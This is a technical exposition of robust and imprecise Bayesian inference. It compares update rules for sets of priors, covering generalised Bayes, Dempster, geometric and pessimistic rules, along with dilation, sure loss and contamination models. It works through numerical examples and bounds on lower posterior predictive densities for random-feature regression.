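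Owhadi and colleagues show that, for a uniform prior on the moments and a single observation with precision δ, the highest posterior mean is at least 1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)), compared with a prior value of 1/2. This bound exceeds 1/2 only when δ is below about 0.00013 for k = 1, and below about 0.00000014 for k = 2. Brittleness might also appear at coarser precision, but the formula does not show that it does.

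### Are the worst cases relevant?

One objection is that nobody would propose a model with a gap exactly where the data later fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst cases in a Bayesian sensitivity analysis always depend on the data, so accepting this objection would mean rejecting the whole method. The reply is partly right, since the lump of prior mass just outside the interval in the previous section also depended on the data. But an analyst can accept the method and still restrict the set to models that someone might have proposed before seeing the data, just as one can restrict the priors to unimodal ones.

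Owhadi and colleagues also argue that the worst cases are not isolated, because the ability to learn from data is a source of instability. In their example, the highest prior expectation of the quantity of interest is 0.5. They require every distribution in the model to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. If α = 1, all the distributions give the data the same probability, so the posterior equals the prior and nothing is learned. With α = 2 the highest posterior value is 0.8, and with α = 10 it is 0.99. The highest prior odds are multiplied by α², the largest possible ratio between two likelihoods.

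If the tolerance γ applies to each observation separately, the multiplier is γ²ⁿ. With γ = 1.1, the highest posterior value is 0.87 after 10 observations and above 0.9999 after 50. More data widen the bounds because the small errors allowed in each observation's likelihood can all favor the same hypothesis.

The same effect limits what a bounded contamination can achieve. In the running example, suppose the contaminating density may differ for each observation and each θ, with η = 0.05 and M = 1. Even if the data come from the baseline model, as the sample grows the lower posterior probability of an interval centred on the true value tends to 0 unless the interval extends at least about 0.9 on each side, whereas the classical interval shrinks to a point. An analyst with a large sample should therefore assume that the contaminating distribution is at least partly shared between observations,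 or accept a permanent limit on precision.

Finite precision offers some protection without further assumptions. If the analyst records x in cells of width w, a contaminating distribution can put at most probability 1 in the observed cell. This has roughly the same effect as a density limit of 1/w, so rounding to the nearest whole number corresponds to the first row of the table and rounding to two decimal places to the third. Rounding also limits how much a gap in the density can lower the probability of the observation. Under θ = 1, the cell from 0.5 to 1.5 has probability 0.38, and a total variation change of 0.05 can reduce this only to 0.33. The brittleness theorems already allow for rounding, but they apply only when it is fine enough relative to the perturbation.

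Another possible remedy is to change the measure of distance. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log ratio of two densities, penalises a deep gap in a density more than total variation does. Owhadi and colleagues object that discrete data cannot confirm that two distributions are close in this sense, and that the divergence may be infinite for models of unknown functions. They leave open what condition would make Bayesian inference stable, and compare it to the limits on step size that keep numerical solutions of differential equations from growing without bound.

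### Single posteriors that allow for a wrong model

Many statisticians change the posterior instead of using worst-case bounds. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w below 1, which gives the data less weight relative to the prior. When the true noise variance is 4 and the analyst assumes 1, as in the first section, setting w = 1/4 restores the nominal coverage in large samples because it doubles the posterior standard deviation. Jewson warns that a single power generally cannot correct the uncertainty of every parameter in a larger model.

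Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior, introduced in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015), gives one justification for tempering. It conditions on the data being close to those observed, instead of exactly equal to them, and can be approximated by raising the likelihood to a power. The paper relates this to older methods that condition on only part of the data, such as Doksum and Lo's use of the sample median.

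Tempering protects against overconfidence but not against outliers. With w = 1/2, the posterior mean in the running example is x/2 instead of 2x/3, so an extreme enough observation can still move it any distance. A heavy-tailed likelihood handles outliers better. Replacing the normal noise with Cauchy noise of scale 1 lowers the posterior mean at x = 6 from 4.0 to about 0.8. The Cauchy prior in the first section moved the mean the other way, to 5.6, because it made a large θ more plausible than a large error. Student's t distribution is the usual heavy-tailed choice, but Jewson cites regression problems in which its tails are too light to ignore outliers completely.

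*An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding* (Kim, 2026) keeps Huber's contamination model and puts priors on its unknown parts. It applies the model to questionnaires that some people fill in without reading. Each response takes one of finitely many values, so the contaminating distribution is a list of probabilities. Kim gives this list a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over such lists, and gives the contaminated fraction a beta prior. Both can be integrated out exactly, which gives an ordinary posterior for θ that averages over contaminations instead of taking the worst one.

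The data may not be able to separate the contamination from the model. Under a uniform Dirichlet prior, Kim proves that the posterior favours values of θ that need the least contamination to explain the data, but it need not converge to a single value as the sample grows. If the true contaminated fraction is η₀ and θ is a binomial success rate, the value needing the least contamination can differ from the true value by up to 2η₀. Under a prior that favours contamination on only a few response values, the posterior converges to the true θ if careless answers are concentrated enough, for instance because people tick the same box throughout. The analyst does not have to know which response values are affected.

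Kim's simulations show both cases. In one experiment, the data are 300 counts, each out of 20. The true success rate is 0.30, and careless respondents have a rate of 0.75. The method's intervals keep close to their nominal coverage with up to 30% contamination, while an ordinary posterior and one tempered with power 0.5 both miss the true rate. When the careless respondents' rate is 0.45, the two groups give similar counts, and every method that uses all the responses is biased towards the careless group.

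Results on real questionnaires were also mixed. Of 394 people who completed a personality inventory, 258 passed two attention checks, and their conscientiousness scores averaged 0.710 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim's method estimated 0.701 from the full sample, compared with 0.668 without correction. For agreeableness, those who passed the checks averaged 0.688, and the method's estimate of 0.645 was slightly worse than the uncorrected 0.652. Careless and attentive answers to the agreeableness questions overlapped heavily, so the model had little information to separate them.

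## Rival update rules and what they do to the bounds

The exact bounds in the previous sections come from the generalised Bayes rule, which applies Bayes' rule to every member of the credal set and takes the lowest and highest results. An analyst with a single probability P who observes B has to update the probability of A to P(A ∩ B)/P(B). When P ranges over a set, the numerator and denominator each have a lowest and a highest value, and several rules combine these values in different ways.

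### Four rules

The lower posterior probability of A under each rule is:

- **Generalised Bayes rule:** the smallest value of P(A ∩ B)/P(B) over the set.
- **Dempster's rule:** 1 − P̄(Aᶜ ∩ B)/P̄(B).
- **Geometric rule:** P̲(A ∩ B)/P̲(B).
- **Pessimistic rule:** P̲(A) P̲(B | A)/P̄(B).

Dempster's rule comes from the theory of belief functions, and Suppes and Zanotti proposed the geometric rule as an alternative in 1977. Caprio and colleagues used the pessimistic rule in 2026 and noted that its bound is never higher than the generalised Bayes or geometric bound.

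To prove this, take any P in the set. P(A ∩ B) = P(A)P(B | A) is at least P̲(A)P̲(B | A), and P(B) is at most P̄(B), so the ratio P(A ∩ B)/P(B) is at least the pessimistic bound. The generalised Bayes bound is the smallest such ratio, so it is also at least the pessimistic bound. The same holds for the geometric bound, because its numerator is at least as large as the pessimistic bound's and its denominator is no larger.

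Gong and Meng (2017) show in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that the generalised Bayes interval always contains both the Dempster interval and the geometric interval. For the geometric rule, the member of the set with the smallest P(A ∩ B) has P(B) at least P̲(B), so its P(A | B), and hence the generalised Bayes lower bound, is at most the geometric lower bound.

For densities, Caprio and colleagues multiply the lower prior and the lower likelihood at each parameter value. With a contaminated prior and an exact likelihood, this gives

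P̲(A | y) = κ π₀(A | y), where κ = (1 − ε)m / [(1 − ε)m + ε sup L].

This is the guaranteed minimum for the lower posterior from the section on contaminated priors. That bound used the highest likelihood anywhere instead of the highest outside A. The retention factor κ is the same for every event except the whole space, which keeps probability 1. In the running example with x = 1 and ε = 0.1, κ is 0.1755/0.2154 = 0.815, and the classical 95% interval has a lower posterior of 0.774. If P̲(B | A) is the lowest conditional probability over the set of priors, the event formula gives a looser bound of 0.69. The table compares the rules, using the density version of the pessimistic rule. Each upper bound is 1 minus the lower bound for the complement.

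| Rule | 95% interval at x = 1 | 95% interval at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | 0.862 to 0.959 | 0.259 to 0.987 |
| Dempster | 0.876 to 0.959 | 0.278 to 0.987 |
| Geometric | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Pessimistic | 0.774 to 0.959 | 0.252 to 0.987 |

The geometric rule returns the classical posterior. The data are least probable when the contaminating mass lies so far from them that its likelihood is practically zero, leaving only the baseline to contribute. The rule therefore does not reveal the conflict between the prior and the data at x = 4, and is useless for checking robustness to this kind of contamination.

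The pessimistic bound is lower than the generalised Bayes bound because its numerator and denominator use different priors. In the denominator, the contaminating mass sits at the peak of the likelihood, which makes the denominator as large as possible. The numerator excludes that mass even when the peak lies inside A. The two bounds agree only if the likelihood gets as high outside A as it does anywhere. This is nearly true at x = 4, because the peak is close to the end of the interval.

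For other events the gap can be very large. An observation of x = 6 is strong evidence that θ > 0, and the generalised Bayes rule gives this event a lower posterior above 0.99999. The pessimistic rule gives 0.013, which is below the event's lower prior probability of 0.45. This bound is valid, but it would badly mislead an analyst who took it as a summary of the evidence.

For upper bounds, Caprio and colleagues use a matching optimistic rule, which divides the highest numerator by the lowest marginal likelihood. For the 95% interval at x = 1, this gives 0.207/0.175 = 1.18, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

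The rules differ much less when the analyst learns an event about θ itself. *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2009) derives the updates for a family of capacities that includes contamination sets. If the analyst learns that θ > 0, the generalised Bayes, Dempster and pessimistic rules all give the same contamination set around the conditional baseline, with ε raised from 0.1 to 0.1/0.55 = 0.18. The geometric rule again removes the contamination. Eichberger and colleagues follow Gilboa and Schmeidler in calling the geometric rule optimistic, whereas Gong and Meng call it pessimistic because of its result in the three prisoners example below.

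### Rules that discard priors

In a published comment on Gong and Meng's paper, Augustin and Schollmeyer describe the first three rules as applying Bayes' rule to some or all members of the set and taking the lowest result, provided the lower probability is 2-monotone. The generalised Bayes rule uses every member. Dempster's rule uses only those that gave the observation its highest probability, which is why economists call it maximum-likelihood updating. The geometric rule uses only those that gave the observation its lowest probability.

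This result does not apply to the running example, because conditioning on x takes place in the joint space of θ and x, where the lower probability is not 2-monotone. The prior that makes x = 1 most probable has its lump at θ = 1, while the prior that makes "x = 1 and θ outside the interval" most probable has its lump just above 2.27. Dempster's formula uses both priors and gives the range 0.876 to 0.959. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the first and gives the single value 0.959.

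A softer rule keeps every prior for which P(B) is at least a fraction ρ of P̄(B) and updates each by Bayes' rule. At ρ = 0 it is the generalised Bayes rule, and at ρ = 1 it is maximum-likelihood updating. Augustin and Schollmeyer discuss the rule as a compromise. Kovach's *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2015) derives it from axioms about preferences and lets ρ depend on the event.

In the running example, this rule removes the wrong priors. At x = 4, the marginal likelihood of the baseline prior N(0, 2) is only 29% of the highest in the set. For the prior with a lump just above 4.27, which causes the low bound of 0.26, the figure is 97%. With ρ = 1/2, the analyst would discard the baseline and keep the prior with the lump, and the bounds would not change. The shape restrictions described earlier are a much better way to remove absurd priors.

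Whether to discard any priors depends on what the set represents. Augustin and Schollmeyer distinguish focusing, which applies unchanged general knowledge to the case at hand, from revision, which changes that knowledge. If the set contains possible distributions of θ in a real population, the data are evidence about which one is right, so revision makes sense. If it records an analyst's unfinished attempt to state a prior, the data do not reveal which prior the analyst held.

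### Contraction and sure loss

An update rule can change a probability interval in the same way whatever the observation turns out to be. Gong and Meng study three such effects:

- **Dilation:** every possible observation widens the interval.
- **Contraction:** every possible observation narrows it.
- **Sure loss:** every possible observation moves the whole interval above its old upper end, or every one moves it below the old lower end.

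The main example is the three prisoners problem. One of three prisoners, chosen at random, will be paroled, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner 1 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names prisoner 2. If prisoner 3 is to be paroled, the guard had to name prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 is to be paroled, the guard could have named either of the others, and named prisoner 2 with unknown probability δ. Bayes' rule gives prisoner 1 a survival probability of δ/(1 + δ), which lies between 0 and 1/2.

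Prisoner 1's prior probability of parole is 1/3. The generalised Bayes rule widens it to the interval from 0 to 1/2, and by symmetry it would do the same if the guard named prisoner 3, so this is dilation. After either answer, Dempster's rule gives 1/2 and the geometric rule gives 0, so both lead to sure loss. Under Dempster's rule, prisoner 1 would sell a ticket that pays 1 if he is paroled for 0.34 before the guard speaks and buy it back for 0.49 afterwards, losing 0.15 whoever is paroled.

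Dempster's rule in effect assumes δ = 1 if the guard names prisoner 2 and δ = 0 if the guard names prisoner 3, and the geometric rule assumes the reverse. Neither pair can be true of one guard. But some decisions do not depend on δ. If the guard names prisoner 2 and prisoner 1 can swap fates with prisoner 3, which is equivalent to the Monty Hall problem, swapping never reduces prisoner 1's chance of survival, because prisoner 3's is at least 1/2.

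Gong and Meng prove that the generalised Bayes rule can neither contract an interval nor lead to sure loss. If every possible observation raised the lower probability of A, the member of the set that gives A its lowest prior probability would give A a higher probability after every observation than before. This is impossible because its prior probability of A is an average of its conditional probabilities. The pessimistic rule cannot contract an interval or lead to sure loss either, since its interval contains the generalised Bayes interval.

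Dempster's rule and the geometric rule can each dilate or contract the bounds on an event's probability. For 2-monotone lower probabilities and a yes-or-no observation, Gong and Meng show that if one rule dilates an event, the other contracts it. In their hypothetical election poll, some respondents leave questions blank, and a candidate's support lies between 0.30 and 0.70. Learning a voter's party, whichever it is, changes these bounds to 0.29 and 0.71 under Dempster's rule, 0.33 and 0.67 under the geometric rule, and 0.17 and 0.83 under the generalised Bayes rule.

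Protection against sure loss has a drawback. Gong and Meng show that if an event's prior interval runs from 0 to 1, neither the generalised Bayes rule nor the geometric rule can narrow it, however informative the observation. Dempster's rule can narrow it, but sometimes without good reason. In an example from Andrew Gelman, a boxer fights a wrestler, nobody knows anything about their chances, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule then gives the boxer a probability of winning of exactly 1/2. Gong and Meng point out that this is sensible if the coin decides the fight, but not if the witness just saw two results that happened to match.

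### When dilation occurs

Two fair coin tosses with unknown dependence show dilation at its most extreme. Before the first toss is seen, the second has probability exactly 1/2 of landing heads. If p is the probability of two heads, that probability becomes 2p after a head and 1 − 2p after a tail. Since p can be anything from 0 to 1/2, either result widens the exact value 1/2 to the interval from 0 to 1.

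Contamination sets can also dilate. Let d = P₀(A ∩ B) − P₀(A)P₀(B), which measures the dependence between A and B under the baseline. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that learning whether B occurred dilates A if and only if ε is greater than all four of these numbers:

- d / [P₀(A)P₀(Bᶜ)]
- d / [P₀(Aᶜ)P₀(B)]
- −d / [P₀(A)P₀(B)]
- −d / [P₀(Aᶜ)P₀(Bᶜ)]

The first comes from the lower probability of A after B, which is (1 − ε)P₀(A ∩ B) / [(1 − ε)P₀(B) + ε]. This is below the prior value (1 − ε)P₀(A) exactly when d < εP₀(A)P₀(Bᶜ). The other three follow by replacing A, B or both with their complements.

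If A and B are independent under the baseline, d = 0 and any positive ε causes dilation. For a baseline of two independent fair tosses and ε = 0.1, the interval for heads on the second toss widens from [0.45, 0.55] to [0.41, 0.59] whether the first lands heads or tails. A baseline with enough dependence avoids dilation. In this example, it would have to give two heads a probability of at least 0.275 or at most 0.225, instead of 0.25.

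In the running example, observing x does not dilate the event θ > 0, because most values of x are informative about the sign of θ. But if the analyst learns only |x|, which is independent of the sign of θ under the baseline, every value widens the interval [0.45, 0.55]. The new interval is [0.44, 0.56] for |x| = 1 and [0.21, 0.79] for |x| = 4.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, identify which neighbourhoods of the uniform distribution are immune to dilation. Among those that stay the same when a density's values are rearranged over the interval from 0 to 1, only density ratio neighbourhoods are immune, so immunity depends on the set's shape rather than its size. A density ratio neighbourhood contains every density whose largest value is at most k times its smallest, for a fixed k.

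These neighbourhoods cannot dilate. Both before and after observing B, the lowest odds on A are the corresponding uniform odds divided by k. The lower probability of A could therefore fall whatever the observation only if the uniform odds on A fell after both B and Bᶜ. They cannot, because the uniform probability of A is an average of its two conditional probabilities.

The same idea works around other baselines if k limits the ratio of a prior's density to the baseline density. But the restriction that gives this immunity also excludes priors with heavier tails than the baseline. For an N(0, 2) baseline, no value of k admits the Cauchy prior with the same quartiles, because the ratio of the Cauchy density to the normal density grows without bound in the tails. An analyst who adopted a set of priors to guard against heavy tails would therefore lose that protection.

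Even an immune set can dilate once the analyst adds independent coin tosses to the model. Suppose θ > 0 has probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and let F be the event that either θ > 0 and a fair coin lands heads, or θ ≤ 0 and it lands tails. F has probability exactly 1/2 before the toss, but between 0.45 and 0.55 afterwards, whichever way the coin lands. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that an event like F exists whenever some event has an imprecise probability strictly between 0 and 1.

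### Is dilation a defect?

For an ordinary Bayesian, free information never reduces the expected value of a later decision. Dilation seems to break this rule. Before the first of the two dependent tosses, a ticket that pays 1 if the second lands heads is worth exactly 0.5. After the first toss, its lower expectation is 0 whatever the result. Someone who values tickets by their lower expectation would therefore pay almost 0.5 to avoid seeing the first toss. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that Weichselberger and Pöhlmann, who encountered dilation in an expert system, suggested not gathering the information that caused it. Wasserman considered such preferences unacceptable.

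Wasserman and Seidenfeld took the opposing view, agreeing with their discussant, Constantinos Goutis, that conditioning reveals indeterminacy that was already there. The exact probability of 1/2 concerned the second toss alone, and nobody knew how the tosses were related. Wasserman and Seidenfeld described dilation as a diagnostic. If the analyst knows that the tosses are independent, the set should contain only distributions under which they are independent. Then p = 1/4 and the dilation disappears.

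The second view is more convincing as an account of belief, but it doesn't solve the decision problem. That problem arises because the person revalues the ticket after each result using a different worst case, p = 0 after a head and p = 1/2 after a tail, and no single p is bad in both cases. The plan "look, but keep the ticket whatever happens" has expected value 0.5 under every member of the set, so looking doesn't lower the expected value if the person sticks to the plan. Economists call the temptation to abandon such a plan a failure of dynamic consistency, and Kovach notes that worst-case decision-makers avoid it only under special restrictions on the set and the information.

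Gong and Meng add that the answer depends on what the interval means. If it estimates an unknown true probability, an interval that is certain to widen is a serious disappointment. If its ends are buying and selling prices, a wider interval only means fewer bets, but sure loss is intolerable.

Outside statistics, *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) links dilation to the failure of two postulates of belief revision, which roughly require that revising beliefs on information consistent with them amount to adding that information. More data does not necessarily remove dilation, since *Divisive conditioning* (1997) finds that it also appears asymptotically in certain robust Bayesian models.

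### Does the grouping of the data matter?

The generalised Bayes rule gives the same bounds whether the analyst processes the data all at once or one observation at a time, as long as the analyst keeps the whole set of posteriors. The pessimistic rule does not have this property.

Suppose the observations are 1 and 3, with ε = 0.1 and an exact likelihood. Processed together, they have a marginal likelihood of 0.01177 and a maximum joint likelihood of 0.0585, at θ = 2. The retention factor is therefore 0.01059/(0.01059 + 0.00585) = 0.64.

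Now process them one at a time. After the first observation, κ = 0.815, so the lower posterior is that of a contamination set around the classical posterior with ε = 0.185. The second observation has a predictive density of 0.0603, and its own likelihood peaks at 0.399. The new retention factor is

0.815 × 0.0603 / (0.815 × 0.0603 + 0.185 × 0.399) = 0.40.

The classical posterior after both observations is N(1.6, 0.4). Its 95% interval has a lower probability of 0.75 under the generalised Bayes rule, 0.61 under the pessimistic rule applied to both observations together, and 0.38 under the pessimistic rule applied to one observation at a time.

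The difference is easiest to see in the odds κ/(1 − κ). Updating on all the data together gives

κ/(1 − κ) = [(1 − ε)/ε] × m / sup L.

Updating on one observation at a time replaces the maximum of the joint likelihood with the product of the separate maxima. In the joint calculation, the contaminating mass must be at the same parameter value for both observations, and the joint likelihood is highest at θ = 2. Separate updating allows the mass to be at θ = 1 for the first observation and θ = 3 for the second, which is impossible under any single prior in the original set.

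For normal observations with variance 1, one-at-a-time updating divides these odds by exp(½ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²), where x̄ is the sample mean. This factor is e ≈ 2.7 in the example, and about 90 for ten observations whose squared deviations add up to 9. The result depends on how the observations are grouped but not on their order. Caprio and colleagues update once on the whole vector of outputs, so the problem does not affect their regression bounds. It would arise if someone applied the rule to a stream of data and used each lower posterior as the next prior.

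Rules that discard priors can also give different results depending on whether information arrives all at once or in stages. Kovach gives an example with four states in which maximum-likelihood updating on the event {s₁, s₂} gives each of the two states probability 1/2. If the decision-maker first learns {s₁, s₂, s₃} and then {s₁, s₂}, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, because the first update discards priors that updating directly on {s₁, s₂} would keep. Within this family of rules, only the generalised Bayes rule is sure to avoid this dependence.

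### What coherence requires

Caprio and colleagues leave the coherence of the pessimistic rule for future work, but part of the question is easy to answer when the likelihood is exact. The updated lower probability is then that of a contamination set around the classical posterior, with 1 − κ in place of ε, so it is coherent by itself.

Walley also requires the prior and updated assessments to fit together. Consider a bet on A at price μ that the parties cancel unless B occurs. It pays 1 − μ if A and B both occur, −μ if B occurs without A, and nothing otherwise. The updated lower probability of A has to be the price at which this bet has a lower expectation of exactly 0 before the observation. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* identifies this condition with the generalised Bayes rule and states that applying Bayes' rule to every member gives the only coherent answer. (Uniqueness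 requires B to have a positive lower probability, so a continuous observation has to be read as a small cell of values.)

The pessimistic rule therefore meets the criterion only where it agrees with the generalised Bayes rule. In the running example at x = 1, the bet on the 95% interval at a price of 0.774 has a positive lower expectation of about 0.017 per unit width of the cell. Under the prior assessments, the analyst is already committed to paying up to 0.862. An analyst who follows the pessimistic rule cannot face a sure loss, but refuses bets that the prior assessments support. The rule therefore gives safe bounds on the generalised Bayes answer rather than coherent updated beliefs.

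## The lower posterior predictive density

An ordinary Bayesian predicts a new observation ỹ by averaging its density f(ỹ | θ) over the posterior. With a set of posteriors, each member gives its own density at ỹ. The lower posterior predictive density is the smallest of these values, and the upper posterior predictive density is the largest.

Wasserman and Kadane's bound does not give these values directly. A predictive density is the posterior expectation of a function of θ, and bounds that are exact for every event can still give loose bounds on an expectation.

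### A search over single parameter values

Suppose that only the prior is contaminated, and write f₀(ỹ) for the classical predictive density. Under the prior (1 − ε)π₀ + εQ, the predictive density at ỹ is

[(1 − ε) m f₀(ỹ) + ε ∫ L(θ) f(ỹ | θ) dQ(θ)] / [(1 − ε) m + ε ∫ L(θ) dQ(θ)].

To minimise this ratio over all contaminating distributions, it is enough to try those that put their whole mass on one parameter value. Let λ be the lowest ratio that any such point mass gives. Then, for every θ,

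(1 − ε) m [f₀(ỹ) − λ] + ε L(θ) [f(ỹ | θ) − λ] ≥ 0.

Averaging over any Q preserves the inequality, and rearranging the average shows that the ratio for Q is at least λ. For a parameter with finitely many values, *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the geometry behind this argument: the contamination set consists of all mixtures of its corners, and each corner combines the baseline with a point mass. The exact lower predictive density is therefore

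inf over θ of [(1 − ε) m f₀(ỹ) + ε L(θ) f(ỹ | θ)] / [(1 − ε) m + ε L(θ)].

In the running example, with x = 1 and ε = 0.1, the classical density at ỹ = 0 is 0.270. The worst contamination is a lump of prior mass at θ = 1.82. This lump has 14% of the posterior weight and gives ỹ = 0 a density of 0.076. The predictive density is then 0.86 × 0.270 + 0.14 × 0.076 = 0.243. A lump further to the right would make ỹ = 0 less likely, but it would fit x = 1 less well and so have less weight.

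The inequality above can also be used to compute the minimum. Sivaganesan (1996), in *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures*, bounds posterior means by a linearisation method of Lavine, Wasserman and Wolpert, which finds the λ at which the smallest value of the left-hand side is 0. For a predictive density, one can start with λ = f₀(ỹ), find the θ that minimises the left-hand side, and take the ratio at that θ as the next λ. In the example, the first pass gives θ = 1.78 and λ = 0.2434, and the second gives θ = 1.82 and λ = 0.2433, after which the answer hardly changes.

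The same argument works for contaminations with a restricted shape. Sivaganesan uses the fact that every density with a single peak at 0 is a mixture of uniform densities on intervals with one end at 0. If the analyst allows only contaminations with a single peak at 0, the search is over these uniform densities instead of single points. The lower predictive density at ỹ = 0 rises from 0.243 to 0.261, and the worst contamination is uniform from 0 to about 3.

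The worst prior depends on the value the analyst wants to predict. For ỹ = 3, the worst lump is at θ = 0.3. For ỹ = 1, lumps at −0.43 and 2.43 are equally bad. So no single prior in the set produces the whole lower curve, and the area under it is less than 1.

### Three lower bounds for one prediction

An analyst who has kept only the lower posterior probabilities of events can still bound the predictive density, by taking the Choquet integral of f(ỹ | θ):

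∫₀^∞ P̲( f(ỹ | θ) ≥ t | y ) dt.

For ỹ = 0, each level set is an interval from −r to r, and the formula for contaminated priors gives its lower posterior probability. The pessimistic rule multiplies every classical posterior probability by the retention factor κ = 0.815. Because f(ỹ | θ) approaches 0 for distant θ, the rule also multiplies the predictive density by 0.815. The table compares the bounds at three values of ỹ.

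| New value ỹ | Classical density | Exact lower density | Choquet integral | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.270 | 0.243 | 0.229 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.299 | 0.287 | 0.274 | 0.244 |
| 3 | 0.0603 | 0.0528 | 0.0499 | 0.0492 |

All three lower bounds are valid, but they differ most where the new value agrees with the old one. At ỹ = 1 the exact bound is only 4% below the classical density, because a lump that explains x = 1 well must also predict ỹ = 1 fairly well. The pessimistic rule does not account for this connection, so its bound is 18.5% below the classical density everywhere.

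### Why the Choquet integral is too low

The Choquet integral equals the smallest expectation over the core of the lower posterior. As in repeated updating, that core is larger than the set of posteriors, so the integral can fall below the exact bound. Caprio points out that this can happen to any credal set; the mixtures of a few probabilities, for example, generally make up only part of the core of their lower probability.

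The three-state example of repeated updating shows which distributions the core adds. The prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the likelihoods are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and ε = 0.1, so the baseline contributes 0.45, 0.135 and 0.045 to the marginal likelihood, a total of 0.63. The analyst wants the predictive probability of a new event that has probability 0.5, 1 and 0.25 in the three states.

This event is least probable when the posterior gives little weight to state 2 and much to state 3. The posterior probability of state 2 is lowest, at 0.135/0.73 = 0.185, when all the contamination is in state 1, where the likelihood is highest. The posterior probability of state 3 is highest, at 0.07/0.655 = 0.107, when all the contamination is in state 3. The Choquet integral uses both values and assigns the remaining 0.708 to state 1, which gives the event a probability of 0.566. But the contamination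 cannot be entirely in state 1 and entirely in state 3 at once. If it is all in state 1, state 3 has a probability of only 0.062, and if it is all in state 3, state 2 has a probability of 0.206. The exact lower probability of the event is 0.576.

The same thing happens in the running example at ỹ = 0. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 has its lowest posterior probability when the lump is at θ = 1, and the interval from −2 to 2 has its lowest when the lump is just above 2. The Choquet integral therefore uses different positions of the lump at different levels, although any single prior has the lump in only one position.

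### Conditioning on an event

The gap disappears if the analyst learns an event about θ itself, such as θ > 0. Eichberger, Grant and Lefort (2009), in *Neo-additive capacities and updating*, study when the core of an updated lower probability equals the set of updated priors. They consider finitely many states and a 2-monotone lower probability, updated by the generalised Bayes rule. The updated priors always belong to this core, but it may also contain other distributions.

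Their proof shows what equality requires. Suppose that the analyst learns B, and let A be a part of B. For A to have its lowest updated probability, a prior must give A its lowest probability and the rest of B its highest. The prior probability of B is then the sum

P̲(A) + P̄(B without A).

One prior can do this for every event in a nested chain only if the sum is the same for each event. In a contamination set, the sum is (1 − ε)P₀(B) + ε for every A that is neither empty nor the whole of B. When the analyst instead observes data with a likelihood that varies with θ, the corresponding sum is the denominator of the lower posterior, (1 − ε)m + ε sup L, where the supremum is over θ outside A. This sum changes with A, so one prior may not be enough.

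With more than three states, Eichberger and colleagues prove that equality holds exactly when the lower probability has the form a + bP₀(A), with a ≤ 0 and a + b ≤ 1, for every event that is neither null nor certain. With three states, equality holds for every 2-monotone lower probability. Contamination sets have this form with a = 0 and b = 1 − ε. The pari-mutuel and total variation models also have it, as long as the formula isn't negative for any event that is neither null nor certain. One of the paper's own examples, 1.2P₀(A) − 0.2 on four equally likely states, is a pari-mutuel model. On a continuous space without point masses, only the contamination sets have this form, because a negative a would give negative lower probabilities to events with small enough baseline probabilities.

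Treating the observation as an event in the joint space of θ and x does not close the gap. The analyst has contaminated the prior but kept the likelihood exact, so the credal set in that space is not a contamination set. Contaminating the whole joint distribution would restore equality but greatly weaken the lower bound. If the analyst records x = 1 in a cell of width 0.1, the cell has baseline probability 0.0195, and conditioning on it raises the contaminated share from 0.10 to 0.1/(0.0175 + 0.1) = 0.85. The lower predictive density would then be about 15% of the classical one.

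### The theorem for random-feature regression

Caprio and colleagues bound the predictive density when both the prior and the likelihood are contaminated. Their setting is random-feature regression, which predicts the output for an input vector x by

Σⱼ aⱼ σ(⟨x, wⱼ⟩ / √d).

Here d is the number of inputs, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the wⱼ are random directions, drawn once and then left alone. Only the N coefficients aⱼ are fitted to the data. With a normal prior centred at 0 and normal noise, their posterior mean is the ridge regression estimate, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on the squared coefficients. The classical predictive distribution for a new input is normal, and its mean is the ridge prediction. (For the two methods to agree, a heavier penalty must correspond to a smaller prior variance. The paper's formula for the prior has this relationship upside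 down, but the slip does not affect the bounds.)

Here θ is the vector of coefficients and y is the vector of all the training outputs. The analyst contaminates the prior with weight ε and the distribution of the outputs with weight η. The contaminating density at the observed data has the same finite value s for every θ. The running example illustrates the four steps of the proof with ε = 0.1, η = 0.05 and s = 1.

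**The denominator.** The pessimistic rule divides by the highest marginal likelihood. The upper likelihood of θ is (1 − η)L(θ) + ηs, and its highest expectation over the contaminated priors is a Choquet integral. For a contamination set, this integral is (1 − ε) times the baseline expectation plus ε times the maximum, so the denominator is

D = (1 − ε)(1 − η)m + (1 − ε)ηs + c, where c = ε[(1 − η) sup L + ηs].

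In the example, D = 0.1667 + 0.0450 + 0.0429 = 0.2546.

The numerator of the lower posterior density is the product of the lower prior, which is the subdensity (1 − ε)π₀(θ), and the lower likelihood (1 − η)L(θ). By Bayes' rule, this product is (1 − ε)(1 − η)m times the classical posterior density. Dividing by D gives the classical posterior density multiplied by 0.1667/0.2546 = 0.655.

**The prediction.** The new observation may be corrupted too, so its lower density given θ is (1 − η)f(ỹ | θ). The theorem takes the smallest expectation of this function over the core of the updated lower probability and computes it as a Choquet integral. The proof supports this step with the result of Wasserman and Kadane, which Caprio and colleagues extended in 2023, that Bayesian updating preserves 2-monotonicity. Those results concern exact posterior bounds and not the pessimistic rule. The step is still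 correct, because the pessimistic update again gives a contamination set around the classical posterior, with share 0.345 in the example. Since f(ỹ | θ) approaches 0 for distant θ, the integral is κf₀(ỹ), with

κ = (1 − ε)(1 − η)²m / [(1 − ε)(1 − η)m + (1 − ε)ηs + c].

This is the retention factor for two contaminations, and setting η = 0 recovers the earlier formula. In the example, κ is 0.622, so the lower predictive density at ỹ = 0 is 0.622 × 0.270 = 0.168.

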